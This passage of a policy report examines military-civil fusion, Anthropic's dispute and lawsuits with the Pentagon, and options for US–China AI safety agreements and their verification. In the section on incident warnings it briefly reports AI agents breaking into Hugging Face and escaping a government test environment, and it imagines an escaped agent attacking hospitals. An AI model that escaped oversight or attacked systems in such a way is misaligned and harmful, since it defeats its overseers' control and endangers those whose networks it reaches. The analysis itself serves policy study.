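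On the fourth test, this evidence shows no sign that developers closer to the military disclose less. That counts somewhat against the view that integration weakens safeguards. It doesn't show that integration strengthens them, because Zhipu differs from the other developers in several ways that have nothing to do with the PLA. It listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 and plans to sell more in Shanghai, so it has investors to reassure. It signed the Seoul commitments before most of its competitors had promised anything. In August it also had an unusually good hacking model, which gave it something to disclose and may also have interested the officers who visited. If so, the model's ability would explain both the openness and the military contact, without either causing the other.

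Nine developers are also too few to support firm conclusions. Three of them (Zhipu, DeepSeek and Moonshot) took notable voluntary steps in the second half of 2026. Even if those steps had been assigned at random, the developer with the closest military contact would have had a one-in-three chance of being among the three. Breaking down the SemiAnalysis count by company would be of limited help, because the nine results available at launch average only one per developer, and a single diligent safety team could change the ranking.

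The missing information could easily reverse the conclusions drawn from this table. Nobody outside the companies knows how much each one tests in private, and secrecy rules hide the military contracts that would matter most. A developer with a large classified contract and a poor record of testing would look the same in this table as one with neither. The reported visits to Zhipu ran until at least August 2026, so any effects on safety practice may not show up in models released before then.

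All nine developers face commercial pressure. Chinese developers compete fiercely on price and release models constantly, so they can lose customers if a test delays a launch by a month. They are also short of advanced chips. Asia Society reports that they have adapted to the shortage, but that engineers spend much of their time making models work on Chinese-made chips, time they can't spend looking for dangerous abilities. These pressures would keep testing and disclosure low even if no developer had ever worked with the military. To separate their effect from that of military work, researchers would need to track a developer's testing budget, staff and release decisions from before its first military contract until well afterwards, and compare them with those of a similar developer that never took one.

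## How American developers that work for the military compare

American AI developers also sell to their country's armed forces, but without a policy of military-civil fusion. If their safeguards come under the same pressures as those of Chinese developers, military work itself is probably a cause, and fusion may add little. The comparison is rough because the two countries' courts and newspapers also differ, and because the best American models are closed while many leading Chinese ones are open-weight.

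### Looser terms in both countries

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all relaxed their limits on military use. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested the company's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google let the contract expire and promised not to design AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms. It withdrew that promise in February 2025. OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses until January 2024, when the company deleted the phrase but kept a ban on developing weapons. By early 2026 Google and OpenAI were both supplying models to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform.

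Anthropic wrote separate, looser terms for the Pentagon. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in the company's lawsuit against the government, describes them in detail. By January 2026, the terms let the Pentagon use Anthropic's model, Claude, for offensive cyber operations and for analyzing foreign intelligence. They still banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human decision.

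DeepSeek and Zhipu removed the bans on military use from their licences during the same few years. Developers can evidently loosen their limits on military use whether or not their country has a military-civil fusion policy.

The military version of Claude also has weaker safeguards than the public one. Anthropic's monitoring of the public version can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. On Claude Gov, the version for national security users, the monitoring only records a risk score for each prompt, and Anthropic can't see the scores. When the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the public version in 2025, Claude refused some of its requests, and Anthropic helped the agency get a version that suited its work. That was sensible for disease researchers, but it also shows that government customers anywhere may treat refusals as faults to fix.

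### The dispute over two limits

The Pentagon began discussing a wider deployment of Claude with Anthropic in autumn 2025. It wanted the company to drop all its limits on Claude's use and permit "all lawful uses". In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put similar wording into every AI contract. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining limits but kept its bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

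Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that the law had not anticipated what AI could do with data about Americans. Anthropic said that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions. According to WFMD, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in developing weapons that operate without human involvement.

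The disagreement was therefore mostly about who sets the limits. Hegseth did not want a supplier to have a veto over lawful operations, and an elected government has a fair claim to decide how its armed forces fight. But the law may permit a task that a model does badly, and the developer may know about the problem before anyone else does.

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" and gave the company three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without limits. Judge Rita Lin, who wrote the California ruling, pointed out that the first threat implied Anthropic was a danger and the second that it was essential to national security. American officials, like Chinese ones, have broad laws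 they can use when a company refuses their demands.

Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal. The formal designation of Anthropic followed on 3 March. Amodei called the safety measures in OpenAI's deal "safety theater" in a message to staff, and Anthropic published his apology after the message leaked.

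Government lawyers said the government's problem with Anthropic was trust. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) quotes one of them warning of a "very real prospect of new red lines". Anthropic's lawyer answered that a customer who doesn't trust a supplier can simply stop buying.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. In August Lin ruled that the government had illegally punished the company for criticising it and denied it a fair chance to respond. The law in her case concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage a military system, and she found no evidence that Anthropic would do so. The day after the designation, the Pentagon official who had called Anthropic "hostile" emailed Amodei to say they were "very close" to a deal.

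In September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon under a broader law from 2018, which covers "any person" who might manipulate a product so that it stops working as the customer needs. In the majority's view, the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic said it had no remote off switch, but the judges replied that the company still shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version.

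Under that reasoning, other developers could also count as supply chain risks just for training a model to refuse a task the Pentagon wants done. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought Congress meant to stop deception and sabotage, not a contractor that openly enforces its own restrictions.

For now, the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and bar its use in defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The Pentagon has said it stopped using Anthropic's products in September. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse expects the court to agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases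 since 2018 (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

### What Anthropic knew about Maven

Claude was reportedly part of the Maven Smart System, targeting software run by the defence contractor Palantir, when the United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. During the war, a strike hit a school in Minab. Amnesty International says the strike was American and unlawful, and that it killed 156 people, 120 of them children. Amodei said in June that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played. He added that a human makes the final decision, and that using Claude in such a strike would not have broken Anthropic's two limits.

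Nobody has shown publicly that Claude contributed to the strike. Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, while Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

Amodei's ignorance is believable because once Anthropic hands a finished model to the Pentagon or a contractor, it can't read the prompts, change the model or shut it down. Lin's order calls the limits on military use "purely contractual", since the company has no technical means of enforcing them. Scientific American had asked whether Anthropic could maintain its ethical limits once its tools were running inside classified networks. On this evidence, it would have to rely on the customer to honor the contract.

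Even asking how the military uses a model can be risky for its developer. After American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January, an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about Claude's part in a military operation. Anthropic later said that it had no objection, but the Pentagon cited the episode as a reason to distrust the company. That reaction may discourage developers from asking such questions again.

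DeepSeek knows as little about a copy of its model on a PLA server as Anthropic knows about a copy of Claude on a Pentagon server. But Claude's weights are private, so the Pentagon still has to get each new version from Anthropic.

### Would anyone hear about a Chinese refusal?

None of the sources discussed so far describes a Chinese developer publicly refusing the PLA and defending its decision in court. The ban in DeepSeek's old licence comes closest.

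Chinese developers may have agreed to what the PLA asked, refused quietly or never been asked. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows how easily a refusal can stay hidden. The two had been negotiating for months before newspapers reported the disagreement in January 2026. If they had settled in December, outsiders might never have learned that Anthropic had objected. A Chinese company in the same position would have stronger reasons to keep quiet, and Chinese newspapers would find it much harder to publish the story.

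The clearest public case of a government punishing a leading developer for refusing military terms comes from the United States. Since a government can apply this kind of pressure without a policy of military-civil fusion, a similar case in China would not by itself prove that the policy was to blame. The American case also doesn't mean that Chinese developers are freer.

### Which differences survive secrecy

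| Point of comparison | United States | China | In classified work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a developer set limits on military use? | Yes, by contract, but the Pentagon now insists on "any lawful use" | Yes, in a licence, though DeepSeek and Zhipu have dropped theirs | Neither country's developers can easily see a breach |
| Can it refuse in public and go to court? | Anthropic did both, and lost its Pentagon business | No reported case | It can decline the work, but secrecy limits what it can say about why |
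| Can outsiders see the contract and its terms? | Partly, and far more after a lawsuit | Award notices name the winner and usually the price | Very little in either country |
| Do civilian safety rules cover military systems? | Mostly not | Mostly not | The armed forces set their own rules |

The two countries differ less than one might expect in how much they disclose about routine contracts. American agencies publish the value of many awards, and anyone can request a contract under the Freedom of Information Act, although officials may withhold classified and commercially sensitive parts. The difference is large when a developer and the military are in a dispute. Lin's order quotes private emails and an internal Pentagon memorandum, and it describes what Claude Gov can and can't do. Much of that would have stayed private if Anthropic had not been able to sue.

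American civilian AI rules exempt military work much as China's do. In April 2025 the White House budget office told federal agencies to test high-impact AI before using it, but exempted AI that forms part of a national security system. California's 2025 law on advanced models requires large developers to publish plans for catastrophic risks, but its definition of those risks excludes lawful activity by the federal government. This similarity is a further reason not to attribute China's exemption to military-civil fusion.

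Exempt systems can still undergo testing. The Pentagon and outside cloud companies test each new version of Claude before the military uses it, and Anthropic neither performs nor supervises those tests. The Pentagon has published its directive on autonomous weapons, which requires that people be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Outsiders can at least read and debate that rule, though they can seldom check whether a classified system complies with it.

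### Is the United States becoming more like China?

The Pentagon's conduct in 2026 gives some support to the view that American military-civil integration is converging on China's. Officials threatened to compel a company to supply its model, demanded the same open-ended terms from every developer, and tried to cut off much of the business of the one that refused. Henderson warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's terms or risk being labelled a threat to national security itself.

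Anthropic's petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), says the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. As the losing party, Anthropic has reason to criticize the ruling, but CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) also argues that it leaves contractors more uncertain. CCIA, a technology trade association, isn't neutral either because it backed Anthropic in the case, but the rule would affect its members directly.

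One counterargument is that courts, newspapers and employees still give American developers protection that Chinese developers lack. Judge Lin blocked the government's wider measures against Anthropic within a month of their announcement, and the company kept criticising the Pentagon while working with other agencies. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, their employers' competitor, as did retired military officers and 149 former judges. Engineers at Alibaba would be unlikely to support DeepSeek in a similar dispute with the Central Military Commission.

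This reply is convincing about what happens to the developer. Anthropic kept its two limits, its public models and most of its customers, although it told the court that the measures together could cost it billions of dollars in 2026. A less wealthy company might have given in.

Protest and litigation have done less to change what the armed forces do. Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns. Similarly, the Chinese military hospital that wanted DeepSeek or Qwen could do without either company. Google's employees got their company to leave Maven in 2018, but the programme continued with other suppliers and has since lost Claude as well.

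## What diplomacy and arms-control research imply for safety agreements

The American and Chinese armed forces each set rules for their use of AI, so only an agreement between the two governments could put the same limit on both. Since 2024 the governments have agreed on a statement about nuclear weapons, a dialogue on AI and a way to warn each other about AI accidents. None of these requires developers to do anything. Research on arms control helps explain why going further is hard, and where military-civil fusion would make it harder.

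### The 2024 sentence on nuclear weapons

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024. They affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" and stressed the need to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that the two countries had never made the nuclear statement before (White House's *On the record press gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024)). China's official summary also included the point about nuclear weapons, Dawn reported.

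The Lima understanding covers the decision to launch, but not the systems leaders use to determine whether an attack is under way. A false alarm from an early-warning model would not breach it, as long as a person then chose to fire back. The Pentagon had already gone further in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision. The Lima promise was also easy to make, since neither leader wanted to hand the launch decision to a machine.

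### China at the summits and the United Nations

China has signed general statements about AI more readily than specific ones about military AI. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) recounts that China signed the Bletchley Declaration at Britain's AI safety summit in 2023 but did not join the governments' statement at the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024. American and Chinese officials held AI talks in Geneva that month, and each country co-sponsored the other's AI resolution at the UN. In February 2025 China signed the final statement of the Paris summit, but the United States did not. Concordia AI points out that the summit produced no concrete safety protocols, so signing required little of the signatories.

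A separate series of summits, REAIM, deals with military AI. China endorsed a short "call to action" at the first, in The Hague in 2023, but not the more detailed "blueprint for action" in Seoul in September 2024. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries attending signed a declaration. China did not sign, but neither did the United States, so military-civil fusion alone can't explain Beijing's reluctance.

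At the UN, China says it supports banning fully autonomous lethal weapons, but it defines them very narrowly. Its 2018 position paper listed five features, including that nobody could stop the weapon once it had started and that it could learn to do things "exceeding human expectations". Militaries would have little reason to buy such a weapon. Simmons-Edler and colleagues criticise such definitions because they leave out most systems that armies already use or soon will. The Straits Times reports that in September 2026 Sun Lei, China's deputy representative at the UN, urged governments to approach military AI cautiously to avoid miscalculation and an arms race. The PLA could agree with that statement without cancelling any of its programmes.

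Beijing wants the UN to be the main forum for AI safety as well. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) proposes a UN-centred system, and Alibaba's cloud business, Tencent and MiniMax contributed to the paper. But most UN members have no advanced models to limit, and the hardest bargaining would still be between Washington and Beijing.

### From the White House to Shenzhen

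Xi told the Shanghai AI conference in July 2026 that AI should "always remain under human control". He made the same case at the White House in September while Trump resisted new curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

The visit still produced some agreement on AI. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists a China-US AI Dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" and "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". According to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, the White House published almost the same text but called the technology "super intelligence", or "SI", and said the two sides had agreed on that name, though the Chinese list doesn't use it.

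The two armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication, but the Chinese list includes this separately from the AI item, which mentions neither weapons nor developers. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating. ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) includes technology competition among the questions the leaders left unresolved.

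On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent added that the US and China would share methods for testing advanced models, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports. A week later, the public still didn't know who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

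Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The article presents this as Xi's view and does not mention military decisions. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that day that Trump had rejected global regulation of AI, although he said afterwards that he and Xi had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed.

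Bessent went much further the next day in an interview with CNBC, which Reuters reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He described the agreement in three ways:

- "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes"
- AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions"
- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved"

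These versions would lead to very different armies. Suppose a general orders an invasion, and thousands of drones then choose their own targets. The first version would forbid this because the drones are making military decisions by themselves. The second would forbid it only if a single drone strike counts as a "major" action. The third would allow it because a human launched the operation.

Voice of America noted that no written statement released after the talks contained such an agreement. Udinmwen (2026) adds in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how it would work. Bessent may well have given a fair account of what the leaders told each other, but PLA officers can't follow an agreement that Beijing hasn't published, and American diplomats can't hold China to it. The leaders are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December and could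 put it in writing then.

### What the statements commit anyone to

None of this legally binds either country. The statements set no deadlines or penalties and don't provide for inspections. The incident channel is the most concrete promise, and the two sides could keep that promise without ever using the channel.

A leader's words can still influence Chinese officials. In January 2025 Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang called unchecked AI competition a "gray rhino", meaning a likely danger that people neglect. Concordia AI notes that top officials seldom use the label and that similar past warnings about finance accompanied concrete government action. Xi's line about human control, which echoes the language on loss of control in China's domestic frameworks, could similarly help a regulator win an argument for tougher tests with a ministry that doesn't want them.

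Xi's line about human control is vague about which humans should have control, and for what purpose. A model that censors the news or helps the PLA break into a power grid, as ordered, is under human control. The line therefore applies to models that escape or resist shutdown, but has little relevance to models that do harm on command.

The *Qiushi* essay of November 2026 on AI and human survival is good evidence that the subject has become respectable within the Party, which would make it easier for Chinese diplomats to raise. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment said its language on existential risk was the strongest to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The essay doesn't commit anyone to anything, though, because a Party journal can't make promises to foreign governments.

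Scientists have been more specific than governments. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) quotes statements from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western researchers. The participants wanted red lines that would trigger the immediate shutdown of a system and all its copies, and they wanted developers to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Wasil and Durgin looked specifically for statements of concern, so their collection doesn't show how common such views are. Neither proposal appears in what the two governments have published since.

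### When inspections show too little or too much

A country that promises to limit a technology usually wants proof that its rival is doing the same. In *Dual Use Deception*, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe (2023) argue that two features of a technology determine how hard that proof is to get. One is how easily an inspector can tell military uses from civilian ones. The other is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy both rely on the technology.

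Limits on missile silos are easy to verify because silos have no civilian use and satellites can photograph them, so each side can count the other's without learning much else. Biological weapons require much closer inspection, because a tank that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon. Inspectors would have to examine records, samples and equipment, and would learn drug companies' secrets, and perhaps military ones, in the process. In 2001 the United States rejected an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention, arguing that it wouldn't catch cheats but would put military and business secrets at risk.

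If a technology's military and civilian uses look alike but only a few sites have it, inspectors can search those sites thoroughly without exposing much else. If the technology is everywhere but the military version is obvious, a quick look is enough. When the technology is widespread and its uses look alike, any inspection thorough enough to detect violations exposes too much else. Vaynman and Volpe compared modern weapons technologies and found that states rarely managed to agree on limits in such cases.

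General-purpose AI seems to belong in that worst category. A DeepSeek model's files are the same in a hospital and in a cyber unit, so an inspector would have to read the cyber unit's work to learn how it used them. Simmons-Edler and colleagues call the gap between civilian and military AI unusually small. Military-civil fusion is meant to narrow that gap further, so the prospects for inspection worsen as the policy succeeds.

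The argument fits AI less well in other ways. Anyone can examine an open-weight model without visiting China, which is how American officials tested GLM-5.2. Procurement records suggest that contractors stand between most developers and the PLA, so an inspector at a developer's office might see few military secrets. Large training runs need thousands of specialised chips and much electricity, which are harder to hide than a flask of bacteria.

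Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors visit ordinary chemical plants, where the owners may cover sensitive equipment unrelated to the inspection. Nobody has yet shown how to inspect a data centre this way, but the convention is a reason not to assume that the theory always holds.

### Five possible agreements

The argument is about limits on weapons, and some AI agreements would need much less inspection than others.

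| Agreement | Who must comply | What the other side must be able to see | How fusion could help | How fusion could hurt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident notification | Governments, and the developers that report to them | Whether a warning is true | One authority can order every developer to report | An accident may look like a military operation |
| Shared test methods | Government testers and developers | The methods and some results | State institutes can spread a method quickly | Tests of hacking skill also interest spies |
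| Withholding dangerous models | Developers and their regulators | Public releases, and who has private access | Beijing can block a release | The PLA may get the withheld model |
| Limits on large training runs | Anyone with enough chips, including the armed forces | The chips and what they are computing | The state can direct companies and computing centres | Inspectors might see military work |
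| Limits on military use | The armed forces | Software inside weapons and command posts | Xi commands the PLA and leads the Party | Little extra harm, since the PLA is secretive anyway |

The advantages in the fourth column come mostly from civilian regulators' power over companies. The disadvantages come more from military-civil fusion, because they arise when outsiders can't tell a civilian laboratory from a military one.

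### Warning each other about accidents

Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test at a Chinese laboratory and starts breaking into American hospitals' computers. The laboratory tells its regulator, Beijing alerts Washington, and American officials learn that it was an accident before they decide how to respond. Such an incident is plausible. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 got out of a British government test environment the following month, The Straits Times reports. It's unclear whether either case would have been serious enough for the new channel.

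If Beijing warned that a Chinese AI agent had escaped, American officials would have to decide whether to believe it. PLA hackers can use the same public models as everyone else, and Beijing could falsely blame an escaped agent for a deliberate attack. A warning about a Zhipu model would be especially hard to trust because a PLA cyber unit reportedly visited the company. Beijing might also hesitate to admit an accident that revealed what a model could do.

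Chinese law also restricts telling foreigners about software flaws, so details of how the agent got in would have to pass through the state, where intelligence officers might withhold them.

A notification channel also works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, according to the Pentagon. Despite these doubts, a notification agreement is worth having, because a false or missing warning leaves each side about where it would have been without a channel.

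### Sharing tests

Siddiqui and colleagues offer some evidence that China and the United States could agree on what to test. They read 44 government and company documents from both countries and found strong or moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy. The shared concerns included unreliable systems and users who don't know enough about the AI they are using. But the researchers collected the documents in April 2024, before Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, which was one of their main American sources.

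The United States and the Soviet Union worked together on nuclear safety because each was safer if the other's weapons didn't explode by accident. The same logic applies to working together on tests of whether a model resists being shut down, since neither the United States nor China gains when the other loses control of a model.

Tests of hacking ability are more sensitive. A test set with hundreds of real software flaws is itself useful to hackers, and the results would show each side how good the other's models were at attacking its networks. Because of fusion, American officials would have to assume that the PLA might see whatever they gave to a Chinese institute. The obvious first step is to use methods that both sides would be happy to publish. Testers in both countries could then run them on the same open-weight Chinese model and compare results without anyone having to open a laboratory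 to foreigners. Closed American models would be harder to test this way, because Chinese testers would need the developers' permission.

### Holding back dangerous models

An agreement to withhold models above a certain level of hacking or biological ability would be the most demanding for developers. The part that bars companies from publishing the weights of such models would be easy to check, because a release by a Chinese company would be widely known within hours. Beijing could probably enforce that part well, given its record of stopping share sales and blocking chatbots.

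Private access is the main difficulty, because a laboratory could keep its promise to the public and still give the model to the PLA without any change visible from outside. The agreement might even give the PLA an advantage, since it would have a hacking tool that defenders had never seen. China would have the same worry about restricted American models such as Anthropic's Mythos.

The agreement could still be worthwhile if its purpose were to keep such models away from criminals and terrorists. Both governments want that, and they can achieve it without knowing what the other's spies have. The agreement would fail to limit military power, and negotiators would do better to say so at the start.

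### Limiting large training runs

A cap on the computing power used to train any one model would have to bind companies, government laboratories and armed forces, or the work would move to whoever was exempt. Analysts can use satellite images to find large data centres and estimate their electricity use, but not to determine whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering questions for millions of customers.

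Yonadav Shavit (2023), in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way to check whether developers are following rules on large AI training runs. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training. The developer would keep a record of the training run, and inspectors would later check a sample of chips to see whether the snapshots matched the record. Inspectors would also need to track chip sales so that nobody could secretly stockpile large numbers of them.

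The idea is meant to reduce the exposure that Vaynman and Volpe describe, because inspectors would check snapshots without reading everything on the machines. It would work best in data centres with only civilian customers. If a Chinese computing centre also served a weapons institute, Beijing would probably keep inspectors out, and Washington would suspect a violation. The Pentagon would be just as reluctant to let Chinese inspectors near the machines that run its own models.

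A cap on computing power would also not limit what the PLA gains through distillation, which uses far less than any likely cap would allow. Trump's rejection of global regulation makes a cap unlikely for now.

### Limiting military use

Developers have almost no part in an agreement on how armies use AI. The PLA and the Pentagon would have to comply, and each would need to know what the other's software did in battle. Simmons-Edler and colleagues give the example of a drone that circles until it finds a target and can switch between waiting for a person's approval and attacking without it. An inspector could watch the drone wait for approval without learning whether it would do so in a war. A model that only advises a commander is even harder to verify, because it can influence a decision to kill without firing a weapon.

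One proposal is to define the systems that need oversight by what they do. A system would qualify if it relied on modern AI with risks such as misidentifying targets, and if that AI helped to decide or advise on the use of force, whether or not a human was watching. This definition would cover far more real weapons than China's definition at the UN. It would make the meaning of an agreement clearer, but it wouldn't help anyone detect cheating.

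Military-civil fusion matters least here, because weapons would be just as hard to inspect if state arms companies had written all the code. The most promising limits are those each side would want to keep anyway. One is the Lima statement on nuclear weapons, which the two governments could extend to early-warning systems without inspections.

### What American restrictions do to safety contacts

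The United States has responded to military-civil fusion mainly with restrictions, some of which affect organizations and researchers whose cooperation a safety agreement would need. In January 2025, it added Zhipu, the first of the leading developers to sign the Seoul safety commitments, to the Entity List. It added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence in March. The academy's chairman, HongJiang Zhang, had signed one of the scientists' joint statements on catastrophic risks in 2024.

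The US Entity List doesn't forbid conversation, and published research is exempt. But an unpublished test for biological weapons skills could count as technology that needs a licence, and a cautious American lawyer might tell a client to avoid meeting a developer on the list. Institutions have overreacted to the list before. In 2019, after Huawei was added, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers barred Huawei employees from reviewing papers for its journals. It reversed the decision within days, after the Commerce Department clarified the rules.

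Supporters of restrictions say that slowing the PLA's suppliers slows the PLA. Bessent calls the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. The risk of being listed can also give developers that want American chips a reason to turn down military work. This could strengthen safeguards, but only if companies believe that staying away from the PLA will keep them off the list.

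The effect on military use is probably modest when the developer publishes its weights. Zhipu released GLM-5.3, which is highly capable at hacking, about 19 months after its listing. Zhipu might have done even better with unrestricted chips, so the case for limiting computing power is stronger than the case for avoiding contact.

The World Internet Conference argues that export controls leave less room for cooperation, though Chinese institutions led the writing of its report and have an obvious interest in that conclusion. The presidents have kept talking despite the restrictions. The Shenzhen meeting went ahead even though the Commerce Department had tightened its chip rules the Monday before. The controls are more likely to harm cooperation between laboratories, where researchers can't rely on a president's help to get a licence.

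Washington could reduce it without giving up the chip controls. Siddiqui and colleagues note that the Biden administration created exemptions so American companies could work with Chinese ones on technical standards. A similar exemption for safety testing could let researchers discuss shutdown tests with Zhipu's staff while the company remained unable to buy advanced chips.

### Who could speak for China

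Several Western governments set up AI safety institutes after the Bletchley summit, and the United States then launched an international network of them. China was not a member when Wasil and Durgin wrote in 2024. In February 2025, a group of Chinese institutions announced the China AI Safety and Development Association at a side event of the Paris summit. The association describes itself as China's counterpart to those institutes.

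Its founders include Tsinghua and Peking universities, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and CAICT, a government-affiliated institute that already tests models for the industry. They have many of the country's best safety researchers. According to Concordia AI, the association said it had the government's backing, but no official had publicly confirmed this by early 2025. Its powers at home and ability to test models were unclear. It also competes with the separate Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which helped write the World Internet Conference's report.

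The association would be a reasonable partner for sharing test methods, which mainly requires expertise. It would be a poor choice to run an incident channel, because it can't speak for the government at short notice or make a developer report an accident. It also has no evident power to stop a release. Agreements on incidents or releases would need the CAC or the ministries, and limits on military use would need the Central Military Commission.

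Some of the founders have ties that would worry American officials. The Beijing academy is on the Entity List, and Tsinghua has won work from the PLA. If Washington chose partners more strictly, it would have few good ones left, because China's top laboratories and universities often have military customers. Chinese officials could raise much the same objection to OpenAI and Google, which supply the Pentagon.
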